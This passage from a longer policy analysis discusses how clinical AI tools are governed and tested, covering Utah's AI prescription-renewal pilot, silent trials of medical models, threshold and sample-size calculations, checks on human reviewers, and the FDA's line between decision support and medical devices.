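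That second argument is doubtful, because the same memorandum proposes laboratory checks for several drugs on the list. It recommends asking patients who take the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the related drug clopidogrel about bleeding, recent use of certain painkillers and planned operations, and sending any "yes" answer to a physician. It also recommends that these patients get a first supply of only 30 days, a physician visit with a kidney test at about day 90 and a physician's review twice a year, and that they have current laboratory results on file. Patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. Long-term users of the steroid prednisone would see a physician at day 60 and then every quarter.

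These proposals keep a scheduled physician visit for the drugs most likely to cause harm and let the software handle renewals between visits. That seems better than reviewing every renewal, even of a vitamin, or treating all 190 drugs alike. The slides for the licensing board list clearer procedures for "certain drugs" among the changes to the pilot but don't name the drugs.

The state has also removed flecainide and butalbital from the list. The office recommended removing flecainide after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about heart rhythm drugs. Butalbital is a barbiturate that was on the list as part of a headache tablet. Clinicians had removed other drugs before the launch but left flecainide on the list, which suggests that the licensing board could have helped at that stage.

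### Liability and a widening scope

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, views the pilot more favourably than the board does. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* quotes her saying it deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand." In her commentary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she objects to the thin evidence before launch and the lack of any plan for an independent evaluation. The state has since begun one. She also points out that physicians use expiring prescriptions as a reason to see patients and check on other health problems. The limit on consecutive renewals preserves some of those visits.

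Her concern about liability was well founded, because Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Patients keep their right to sue, and the office now states that companies in such pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves.

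The office says that a licensed physician stands behind every renewal and that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". But in the signed agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several professional conduct rules against a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber, as long as the clinician relied on the software and had no direct contact with the patient. In phase one, the physician has at least read the case. In phase three, most prescriptions would carry the name of a physician who hasn't read the case and wouldn't face discipline for that alone. An injured patient could still seek compensation, but the physician's name would add little of the protection a licence normally provides.

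Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after its adoption without the scrutiny it received beforehand. The agreement makes this possible because the office's director can approve changes to Doctronic's plan in writing after consulting the licensing division. So far, the office has used its powers to make the pilot stricter, but Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss, and Oskowitz told AP that he envisions the software ordering tests and analysing the results.

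Each such change would also weaken the evidence from phase one, because the reviewed cases came from a different version of the software or a different list of drugs. Returning the affected drugs to full review after a major change would solve much of this problem. Doctronic has a reason to resist such a rule because it would require more physician time, so the state has a reason to write the rule into any extension.

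Utah has also gone beyond renewals with a separate pilot that allows software from Nolla Health to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. The company can apply to move to the next stage only after the software has agreed with physicians in at least 95% of hundreds of cases and has missed no condition that should have stopped it from prescribing. Lawmakers in other states have proposed licensing AI medical services outright.

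## Testing a tool locally before its output can change care

Utah tried Doctronic's software on live requests, with a physician checking each renewal before it went to the pharmacy. A hospital can find many faults earlier, before a tool's output reaches anyone who treats patients. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, researchers develop a model on past data, run it silently on current patients, and only then let clinicians see its output (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022, *The silent trial*).

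Their example is a model that reads ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Some of these infants need surgery and others recover on their own. To tell them apart, doctors repeat the ultrasound for years and may order a more invasive test with a radioactive tracer and a catheter. The team hoped the model would spare some infants that test and get others to surgery sooner.

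### Writing down the action

The hospital's first step, which needs no data, is to write down who will receive the output, what they will do with it and how quickly, and what will happen to patients without an alert. This determines which errors matter, and it can expose a mismatch like the one between need and cost in the care-management programme. It can't show whether the predictions are accurate.

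The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published guidance in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that works with health systems, technology companies and patient advocates. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* advises hospitals to decide how often to check a tool by asking how close it is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performs poorly.

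### Past records and calibration

The hospital then runs the tool on its own past patients, whose outcomes are known. This test can reveal poor discrimination, as the Michigan validation did for Epic's sepsis model, provided the hospital excludes scores produced after clinicians had begun to act. But analysts usually take past records from a tidy archive, so the test can't show how the tool will perform when laboratory results are late or fields are missing in the live system. The Toronto model did well at this stage, with an AUROC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69% on a random fifth of the original data.

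To check calibration, the hospital groups patients by predicted risk and counts how many in each group had the event. If the predictions are consistently too high, the hospital may be able to correct them by rescaling, without retraining the model.

A model's calibration can change quickly. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a model that researchers ran silently in a hospital from May 2020. In the retrospective test data, 20.3% of cases got worse within 96 hours, compared with 10.1% in the first month of live use. A model that learned its probabilities from the first group may overstate risk in the second, unless the chest X-rays it uses already show that the newer patients are less ill.

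Good calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If one patient in ten deteriorates, a model that gives everyone a risk of 10% is perfectly calibrated overall, but it can't help anyone decide whom to see first.

### Choosing a threshold by net benefit

To compare thresholds, a hospital can use net benefit, which puts false alarms and missed cases on one scale:

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × p/(1 − p)

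Here n is the number of patients and p is the risk at which a clinician would act. A physician who would start treatment at a 20% risk accepts four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false positive counts as a quarter of a true positive (0.20/0.80 = 0.25). If the action is a quick look at the chart, p might be 2%, and a false positive counts as 1/49 of a true positive.

In the constructed example, the original threshold flagged 40 ill and 95 healthy patients out of 1,000, and the lower one flagged 47 ill and 285 healthy patients. At p = 5%, the original threshold gives

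40/1,000 − (95/1,000) × (0.05/0.95) = 0.035.

That is worth as much as finding 35 ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. The table gives the same measure for other choices. Acting on no patients always scores zero.

| Risk at which one would act (p) | Original threshold | Lower threshold | Acting on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 38.1 | 41.2 | 30.6 |
| 5% | 35.0 | 32.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 16.3 | −24.3 | −187.5 |

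The lower threshold is better for the quick look at the chart, but it is worse than having no tool for a treatment that physicians would start at a 20% risk. The two thresholds are equally good for an action that physicians would take at a risk of about 3.6%. The lower one finds seven more ill patients but raises 190 more false alarms, or about 27 for each extra patient found. It is therefore worthwhile only if finding one more ill patient is worth at least that many false alarms.

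Clinicians may disagree about p, and a hospital that picks it after seeing the results can justify almost any threshold. It is better to agree on a plausible range beforehand and check whether the same threshold performs best across that range. The formula also counts flagging a patient as a full benefit even when clinicians would have found that patient anyway, and it leaves out alert fatigue.

### Counting the cases in each subgroup

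The hospital also needs to measure sensitivity in each subgroup, and small groups may have few patients with the condition. To estimate a sensitivity s to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, takes about

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s)/d²

patients with the condition. For a sensitivity of 85% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15/0.05², or about 196. If 5% of the subgroup has the condition, the hospital needs records for about 3,900 of its members. If the subgroup makes up a tenth of all patients, it needs about 39,000 records in total.

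The Toronto team reported a sensitivity of 100% for girls in a later test of its model, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%, but the test included only six scans of obstructed kidneys from girls. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, six successes out of six are compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 61%, because 0.61⁶ is about 5%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the test's 75 scans of obstructed kidneys came from 28 patients, so the six scans may represent only two or three girls. Kwong and colleagues took the subgroup results as support for the model's overall safety, but the test included far too few girls to justify that conclusion for girls.

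A hospital with fewer than 196 cases can go further back in its records, though care may have changed since then. It can also ask the vendor for results in the subgroup, or it can pool cases with other hospitals that use the same version. When pooling, it has to check that the same score means the same thing at each hospital, which wasn't true of Epic's revised sepsis model. The hospital can also accept a wider margin of error. About 49 cases give an estimate to within 10 points, which is enough to detect a large failure.

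If even 49 cases aren't available, the hospital should record the tool's performance in that group as unknown. It can still run the tool for these patients while it collects cases, as long as a low score doesn't delay their care or remove them from a clinician's list. The extra work is limited because the group is small.

### A silent trial that stopped a model

The Toronto team ran its first silent trial from August to December 2020, with 523 kidney scans from 150 patients. The AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance. At the team's chosen threshold, sensitivity was 100% and specificity was 0%, so the model classified every kidney as obstructed and would have suggested surgery for every patient in a live clinic.

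The team first looked for differences between the patients. Those in the trial were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEG before running the model, the AUROC rose to 0.84. The test on past data couldn't have found this fault because its images came from the same collection as the training images.

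A repair that works on the cases that revealed the fault may not work on others, so the team retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial with 711 scans. The AUROC was 0.92 and sensitivity was 99%, but specificity was only 52%. At those rates, about one in five kidneys that the model flagged was obstructed. The model may be good enough to help doctors decide which children can safely skip an invasive test, but far too few of the flagged kidneys were obstructed to send a child to surgery based on its result.

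The length of a silent trial determines what it can measure. The COVID-19 model produced a prediction about two seconds after the software requested an image, so a month was enough to show that the system worked technically. But only 38 of the 375 examinations in that month preceded a deterioration. With so few, an estimated sensitivity of 85% would be uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a longer silent trial of 1,052 admissions over six months at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The team calculated the model's results for each month. Monthly results can reveal a decline in performance before any clinician relies on the model.

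Silent trials can also test thresholds, local fairness and how the tool fits into staff routines, according to *Artificial intelligence in context*, which introduces CANAIRI, an international project on these trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* finds that researchers have paid less attention to silent trials than to model development or clinical trials. CANAIRI is now developing guidance for silent trials, Adelaide University reports in *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

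A silent trial can't show what clinicians will do with the output, and it raises an ethical problem. In Penda's 2025 study, the hidden software gave a red warning about a patient who later died. The warning might not have changed anything, but a hospital should decide before a silent trial whether anyone will watch for such cases and when they may step in. Each intervention makes the trial slightly less silent, but that seems acceptable for a few patients in immediate danger.

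### Releasing it in stages

Once clinicians can see the tool's output, the hospital can test whether it improves care. It can turn the tool on in a few randomly chosen wards, much as Penda did with clinicians, and compare them over the same weeks with wards that don't have it yet. Comparing each ward with its own past gives weaker evidence, because staffing, season and other projects also change.

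A hospital can use a staged release to learn whether the tool changes waiting times, tests or prescriptions, but one hospital can rarely show that the tool saves lives. Suppose 15% of sepsis patients die and an alert reduces this to 12%, a large benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction, the hospital would need about 2,000 sepsis patients with the alert and 2,000 without. With 500 sepsis patients a year, this would take eight years, and longer if the hospital assigned the alert by ward instead of by patient.

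The hospital can instead measure how soon patients with sepsis get antibiotics and how many patients without an infection get them. Both can change within months, and a rise in the second is an early sign of harm. But giving antibiotics sooner doesn't prove that more patients survive, so someone still has to run the larger trial across many hospitals.

### Monitoring and retesting

Patients, equipment and software change after a tool is released. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI advise hospitals to check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than administrative ones, to specify in the contract who monitors the tools, and to have vendors tell them about updates that may require an extra check.

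The easiest measure to track is the share of patients who trigger an alert. A jump like the one in Epic's sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic is enough to justify an investigation. But a stable alert rate doesn't prove that the tool is still accurate, because the tool could be flagging the same share of patients but the wrong ones.

Measuring accuracy becomes harder once the tool is in use, because a successful alert can prevent the event it predicted. Suppose the condition in the constructed example is a sudden deterioration, and staff responding to alerts prevent it in 20 of the 40 patients the tool correctly flagged. The records then contain 20 true positives, 115 false positives and 10 missed cases. Positive predictive value seems to have dropped from 30% to 15% and sensitivity from 80% to 67%, although the tool hasn't changed. If the vendor retrained the model on these records,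 it might learn to classify the 20 rescued patients as low-risk.

One remedy is to keep hiding the output for a small random share of patients. This is defensible while nobody knows whether the alert helps, but much less so once that is known. A hospital can also have clinicians review a sample of charts and judge whether each alert was justified when it appeared, though the reviewers may disagree.

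The hospital needs to test the tool again after an update. It can run the new version alongside the old one, without showing clinicians the new output, and examine the patients on whom the two disagree. If they disagree on 40 of 1,000 patients, only those 40 cases can show which version is more accurate. A version that corrects 20 errors and makes 20 new ones has the same overall accuracy, but if the new errors mostly affect one subgroup, those patients are worse off. The threshold may also need to change. Rerunning stored cases is quicker and will catch gross faults, but it can't show how the new version performs on patients or equipment that have changed since the hospital collected those cases.

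### Testing the reviewers

Most hospitals that test a tool don't test the professional who is supposed to catch its mistakes. The figure they are most likely to have is the override rate, the share of recommendations that clinicians reject, and it is easy to misread. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong:

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | Override rate | Errors that reach patients |
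|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50 |
| Catches every error | 50 | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| Catches few errors | 10 | 40 | 5% | 40 |

A low override rate can mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking it. A higher rate doesn't prove that the review is good, either. At Penda, the panel of family physicians considered most rejections of red warnings unjustified. Legion Health's pilot in Utah could also meet its pass mark without any real review, because a physician who approved everything without reading would produce 100% agreement.

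Hospitals should record overrides and the reasons for them. Repeated rejections with the reason "patient on dialysis" would point to a missing exception in a sepsis protocol. Records can also show that review changes decisions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports on a Medicare pilot of AI in prior authorisation, which decides whether the insurer will pay for a treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after review by clinicians. The clinicians clearly changed some of the AI's decisions, although these figures don't show whether they were right to do so.

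A hospital can directly measure how many mistakes reviewers catch by adding a few cases with deliberately wrong recommendations to their queue. These seeded errors should involve invented patients, or the hospital should block the result before it reaches a real patient. They should be rare, because reviewers who expect many errors will check more carefully than usual. They should also resemble the tool's own mistakes, including plausible ones.

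If reviewers catch 13 of 20 seeded errors, their true detection rate could be from about 41% to 85%. Estimating a rate of 65% to within 10 points takes about 88 seeded errors, or roughly five months at four a week. The result is therefore more useful for judging the whole review process than for ranking individual clinicians. Staff should know that the hospital runs such tests, even if they don't know when, or they may reasonably see them as a trap.

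Time per case can show that a review wasn't thorough, since nobody can read a long transcript, a note and a message in 20 seconds. But a long review isn't necessarily careful, because the physician may have been on the phone. If managers set a minimum time, some reviewers will leave the case open until that time has passed.

The hospital also has to look for missed cases among patients without an alert. Random spot checks find few of them, so it should look where misses are more likely. In the constructed example, suppose seven of the ten missed patients are among the 165 with scores just below the threshold. Reviewing those 165 would take 27.5 hours at ten minutes each and find all seven, if the reviewers made no mistakes. Reviewing 165 patients chosen at random from all 865 without an alert would find about two of the ten. To catch missed patients with scores far below the threshold, the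 hospital should also check the later records of all 865 for emergency returns, transfers to intensive care and new diagnoses.

### What guidance and reporting standards ask

The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance covers much of this sequence, but only in outline. It recommends that before buying a tool, hospitals ask the vendor how it tested the tool, how it looked for bias and in which populations, and whether it will adjust or validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. It also recommends that hospitals check for bias before and after release, train staff on each tool's limits, and report AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent organisation. It doesn't set a minimum number of cases, an acceptable error rate or a way to measure the quality of clinicians' review. Both the guidance and the certification programme that the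 Joint Commission plans to base on it are voluntary.

Two reporting standards are more specific about evidence. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies that develop or test prediction models. Researchers following it should report discrimination, calibration and performance in important subgroups, with confidence intervals. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early studies in which clinicians use AI decision support with patients. Researchers following it should report how often users agreed with the tool, why users did not follow its advice, which errors occurred and whether the software changed during the study. These standards govern what researchers publish, so a tool can perform poorly in a study that fully meets them. For a hospital, they are mainly useful for identifying what is missing from a vendor's evidence.

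### The end of the federal disclosure rule

Hospitals will soon be entitled to less of that evidence. Since January 2025, vendors of federally certified health-record software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. These include who developed and funded the tool, its intended use and known risks, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), they also include uses that the developer considers out of scope.

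On 28 October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, published a rule that removes these requirements. It takes effect on 28 December. The rule also ends vendors' duty under the programme to manage the risks of their predictive tools, though vendors may still have obligations under contracts, FDA rules and nondiscrimination law, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. ONC argues in the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that fewer requirements will give developers more time to support providers' specific needs.

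Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC gave three specific reasons for dropping the disclosures: clinicians rarely opened them during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and nondiscrimination rules. The first reason is probably true, but it overlooks hospitals' purchasing, governance and safety teams, which several commenters told ONC needed the information most. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirement.

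Hospitals needed to test tools locally even when they had the disclosures. The Toronto team, for example, could not have learned from a description of the training data that its new images had the wrong file format. But the disclosures could show a hospital, before anyone spent months testing a tool, that it had learned from very few children or that its intended use differed from the hospital's plan. Hospitals can still demand the 31 facts in their contracts and with each update. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their agreements and notes that ONC doesn't expect developers to pass their savings on as lower prices. According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), ONC may return to AI oversight in its next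 rule, but it is unclear whether that would restore any disclosure.

### How many hospitals test

In a 2023 survey of American hospitals, 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias, according to Healthcare Dive's summary of a study in *Health Affairs*. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to test models that predicted inpatient risks than those for outpatient follow-up.

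Figures for 2024 look better than those for 2023. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 82% assessed accuracy, 74% assessed bias and 79% monitored models after introducing them, according to *Are hospitals actually using AI?* in Becker's Hospital Review. But the two years may not be comparable, because the 2023 figures counted only tests on the hospital's own data. The federal brief behind the 2024 figures, from ASTP (2025), as ONC was then called, adds that fewer hospitals did these checks for all or most of their models, so a hospital may have carefully tested its sepsis alert and no other model. Hospitals also reported these figures themselves, and the figures don't show whether the tests were any good.

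### Hospitals that can't afford the tests

Small hospitals have less money for testing and fewer patients to test on. A hospital with 40 sepsis cases a year would need almost five years to collect 196, before dividing them into subgroups. In the 2023 data, richer hospitals and members of larger systems were more likely to test locally. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that small, rural and independent hospitals are also far behind in using predictive AI. If every hospital had to complete the whole sequence alone, many would go without tools that might help most where specialists are scarce.

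The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI advise hospitals to scale monitoring to the risk and to use existing quality and safety committees where possible. Hospitals can also get help from contractors or the vendor. The two organisations plan to produce playbooks with baseline controls, and the Coalition is preparing a registry to help hospitals learn from one another's incidents. Vendor monitoring is the easiest of these to arrange, but a vendor has a commercial reason not to look hard for faults in its own product. A shared test by a group of hospitals would avoid that conflict and provide more cases for each subgroup.

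Even after a shared test, each hospital needs to do some testing of its own, because its data feed and staff may differ from those in the test. But it needs only a few cases to find the most damaging technical faults. If the Toronto model had truly had a specificity of 69%, the chance of its flagging ten healthy kidneys in a row, from ten different children, would have been about one in 120,000. Ten such scans would therefore have been enough to show that something was badly wrong. A small hospital can run a check of that size before switching a tool on and after every update. It can also add a few seeded errors to its own queue to test whether its clinicians notice them, which no other hospital can do for it.

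## The FDA's line between decision support and a medical device

If US law classes clinical software as a medical device, its maker must meet the FDA's requirements, which can include clearance or approval before sale. Software outside the legal definition can reach hospitals without any FDA review, so a hospital's own test may be the first independent one.

Congress set the current boundary in the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016. Section 3060(a) removed some software from the definition of a device, including decision support that meets four criteria. The FDA published guidance interpreting the criteria in 2022, revised it on 6 January 2026 and replaced that revision on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, but developers can use it to see how the agency currently intends to apply the law.

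### The four criteria

To qualify for the exemption, software must meet all four criteria. The examples in the last column follow the FDA's interpretation.

| | The developer must intend the software to | Software that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work without analysing medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment | A program that looks for tumours in mammograms |
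| 2 | Display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline | A program that works from a file of the patient's genetic variants |
| 3 | Support a health professional, or give one recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment | An app that advises patients |
| 4 | Let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them | An alarm for stroke or sepsis |

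The first two criteria concern the data the software uses. A mammography tool like the one in the Swedish trial is a device in the United States because it analyses images, however carefully radiologists review its output. The boundary is less clear for other data, and the FDA acknowledges a continuum between medical information, such as a single blood glucose result, and a pattern, such as the readings from a continuous glucose monitor. Software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several intravenous fluids can be exempt, while software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings to warn of deterioration is a device.

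### Options and directives

Under the third criterion, software may inform or influence a professional's decision. In the FDA's view, it may not give a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, or replace the professional's judgment. A list of options qualifies, even if the software ranks them. Utah's renewal chatbot deals directly with patients and makes the renewal decision itself, so it doesn't seem to qualify. But the law firm Covington points out that the guidance doesn't squarely address AI-generated prescription renewals.

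The 2022 guidance was stricter about single recommendations. Congress had written "recommendations" in the plural, and the FDA took this to mean that exempt software should offer a list. When a patient had only one suitable treatment, developers had to add unsuitable options or accept regulation as a device.

Since January 2026, the FDA has used enforcement discretion in such cases, meaning that it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the criteria. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, an analysis by another law firm, Cooley, describes such software as potentially non-device. Covington maintains that the FDA hasn't changed its interpretation of the law, and the text supports Covington because a specific output still fails the third criterion. The product therefore remains a device in law, and the FDA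 could start enforcing the rules again without action by Congress.

### The paired examples

To show how far this discretion goes, the FDA pairs software that benefits from it with similar software that doesn't. These are five of the pairs:

| Software | Enforcement discretion | Still a focus of FDA oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular risk, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Risk of future events | Risk in the next 24 hours |
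| Recommendation of a specific antibiotic | Uses symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Choice of care pathway for back pain | Chronic low back pain | Acute pain from an injury or another emergency |
| Risk of death with a lung transplant | 90 days and one year after surgery, for planning | During surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |
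| Draft radiology report with a diagnostic recommendation | Works from the radiologist's findings | Analyses the image itself |

The two cardiovascular examples use the same inputs and differ only in time period. The distinction is reasonable because a physician has time to check a long-term risk, while a warning about the next 24 hours calls for a quick response. But a long-term score can still cause harm if it wrongly puts a patient at low risk, because the patient could go without preventive treatment for years. The biased care-management score also made predictions a year ahead.

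Other pairs differ in the data the software uses. Cardiovascular software also no longer qualifies for discretion if it adds genetic variants whose relevance nobody has established. None of the pairs depends on how accurate the software is or how often professionals follow its recommendations.

The FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate", as Covington notes, so developers have to make the first judgment themselves. The agency gives some help with an example of diagnostic software, which may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". For the hypothetical breathless patient with a 40% chance of pneumonia and a 35% chance of a blood clot, the software would clearly have to present more than one. But software can follow this rule only if it can identify when the alternatives are improbable, and a language model's stated confidence may be unreliable.

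### Information and time for an independent review

The FDA recommends that, to meet the fourth criterion, the software or its labelling state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. The software or labelling should also explain in plain language how the developers built and tested the software, including any groups in which its performance is untested or varies widely. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out missing or unexpected data. It should put the most useful information first to avoid overloading professionals. Developers may use other methods that also let professionals review the recommendations independently.

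One of the FDA's examples shows that disclosure can determine whether a program counts as a medical device. The program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the patient's record and the radiologist's report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, the decision isn't urgent, and the users have the necessary training. The program is still a device because professionals can't see which facts it takes from the record, which ones most influenced the recommendation, or whether the test patients resembled their own. The same algorithm could be exempt if professionals had this information.

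This gives developers a good reason to disclose how their software works. But if ONC is right that clinicians rarely open such disclosures during care, an exemption based on a professional's ability to read them offers less protection than it seems to.

The FDA also considers whether professionals have time to review the advice. Software for critical, urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, no matter how much it discloses. The 2022 guidance placed this limit under the third criterion, and critics said the law contained no such condition. Moving the limit to the fourth criterion has made little practical difference, according to Covington, and the FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical. It does treat predictions for the next 24 hours as time-critical, as well as predictions that a heart failure patient will need hospital care, even if they use daily measurements.

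Epic's sepsis alert seems to fit the FDA's description of a device that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition and raise an alarm. A sepsis alert can fit that description even if the FDA has never reviewed it, so a hospital should ask the vendor whether its version has FDA clearance.

The FDA bases the time limit on automation bias, which it believes increases when a professional has to act urgently. Cooley objects that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their practice, and that the FDA cites only a 2004 article from an aerospace institute. Cooley's criticism of the evidence is fair, and the pathology experiment described earlier gives the FDA's view only partial support. But wrong advice also misled the Lahore physicians, who had time to think, which is a reason to extend the concern to unhurried decisions while keeping it for urgent ones.

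### One antibiotic tool in three versions

Suppose a tool helps physicians choose an antibiotic for adults with a urinary infection who are in no immediate danger. It uses the patient's symptoms, allergies, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics to estimate how likely each drug is to work. For one patient, it estimates an 88% chance of success for drug A, 86% for drug B and 70% for drug C.

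**The tool lists the options.** It shows the physician all three drugs, their estimated chances of success and the evidence behind them. It uses only medical information and leaves the choice to the physician. The tool is exempt if its developer also provides the recommended disclosures. The FDA gives a similar example of software that lists diagnostic and treatment orders for adults with symptoms of pneumonia.

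**The tool recommends one drug.** If the screen shows only drug A, that is a specific treatment output, so the tool is a device, and enforcement discretion applies only if drug A is the only appropriate choice. That claim would be easy to defend for a patient who is allergic to the other two drugs, but not for this patient, because drug B is only two points behind. The FDA's antibiotic example doesn't explain how the software would establish that no other drug is suitable. A cautious developer could have the tool show a single drug when it has ruled out the others, and a list otherwise.

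If the tool places the order itself, the pharmacy dispenses drug A unless the physician cancels the order in time. The software has replaced the physician's judgment, so it is a device. Enforcement discretion wouldn't apply, because it covers recommendations for a professional to consider, not actions the software takes itself.

Many products fall between the last two versions. They prepare an order that takes effect only when the physician signs it. None of the FDA's paired examples covers this arrangement. It is probably closer to a recommendation, because nothing happens without the physician's approval. But accepting the order takes one click while choosing another drug takes several, so the design may favour the software's choice.

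The intended patients matter as much as the format. If the developer sold the same tool for patients with suspected sepsis, even the list would probably count as a device, because the physician would have little time to review it.

### The case for a looser line

In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report that FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the January revisions were meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They note that the agency didn't ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. Still, the revision met less opposition than the 2022 version. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* reports that Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician, complained in 2024 that the earlier version departed unacceptably from the Cures Act.

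The strict rule on lists was hard to defend on safety grounds. Adding an unsuitable drug to make a list longer doesn't help, and a hurried physician might choose it. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, a list of five diagnoses didn't reliably improve accuracy. Physicians also consult textbooks and guidelines that recommend a single treatment. A program that finds the passage that applies to a patient may save time without adding much risk.

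Regulation can also delay useful software. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that badly designed rules could keep helpful tools from patients and discourage investment. It expects generative AI to improve diagnosis, expand care in underserved communities and reduce clinicians' paperwork. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, which would benefit from lighter rules, but delay does matter if it holds back tools like AI Consult, which improved clinicians' decisions in Kenya, though it did not clearly improve their patients' health.

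Supporters can also argue that the FDA doesn't need to review every source of advice a clinician might use, because they remain responsible for the decision and have information about the patient that the software lacks.

### What the exemption doesn't measure

The main weakness of the exemption is that it depends on what the developer intends, not on what professionals do. Suppose the antibiotic tool's top choice is wrong for 50 of 1,000 patients, and physicians notice every error when they check the advice. The three versions might then produce these results:

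| Version | Legal status | Share of cases physicians check | Patients given the wrong drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists options | Exempt | 10% | 45 |
| Recommends one drug | Device, perhaps with enforcement discretion | 60% | 20 |
| Places the order | Device | 0% | 50 |

The shares are invented, and a list might well encourage more checking than a single recommendation. But if physicians routinely chose the first item on the list, the exempt version could do almost as much harm as the automatic order. The criteria don't require anyone to find out how often physicians do this.

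The FDA notes in its guidance that some developers may need usability tests to see whether they meet the fourth criterion. Such a test could include wrong recommendations and count how many the professionals reject. Even a test as small as the Lahore trial could reveal an obviously ineffective review before the product went on sale, though hospitals would still need to test their own reviewers in routine use.

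### Generative AI and the AMA's proposals

The January guidance contains very little about AI. The FDA (2026) took up generative AI in a discussion paper on 18 August and asked for comments by 19 October. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes the paper's two proposed scales for assessing risk: how independently the software acts, and how much harm a wrong output could do. The independence scale runs from providing information, such as a health risk score, to prescribing drugs or starting a set of orders. The three antibiotic tools would fall at different points on that scale, so a small change in a product's display wouldn't have to move it from no oversight to full oversight.

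However, the FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle which generative AI functions are devices (Covington, 2026). It mentions clinical decision support only in a footnote, and its approach would almost certainly require new legislation, according to Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026).

The FDA is considering whether to evaluate these products somewhat as medical authorities evaluate clinicians, by testing their knowledge and reasoning instead of every situation they might face. It may also accept more uncertainty before sale if products are monitored more closely afterwards. This could suit software that answers open-ended questions, which no test can cover completely. But a model's answer can change with the wording of the question, as GPT-4's advice on lung cancer surgery did, so a competence test would need to word each question in many ways.

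In its proposals to the FDA, the AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. On 13 October it also released a voluntary framework for agentic AI, meaning software that carries out clinical functions with some independence. Its central principle, quoted by Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance." Clinics using the framework would ask four questions:

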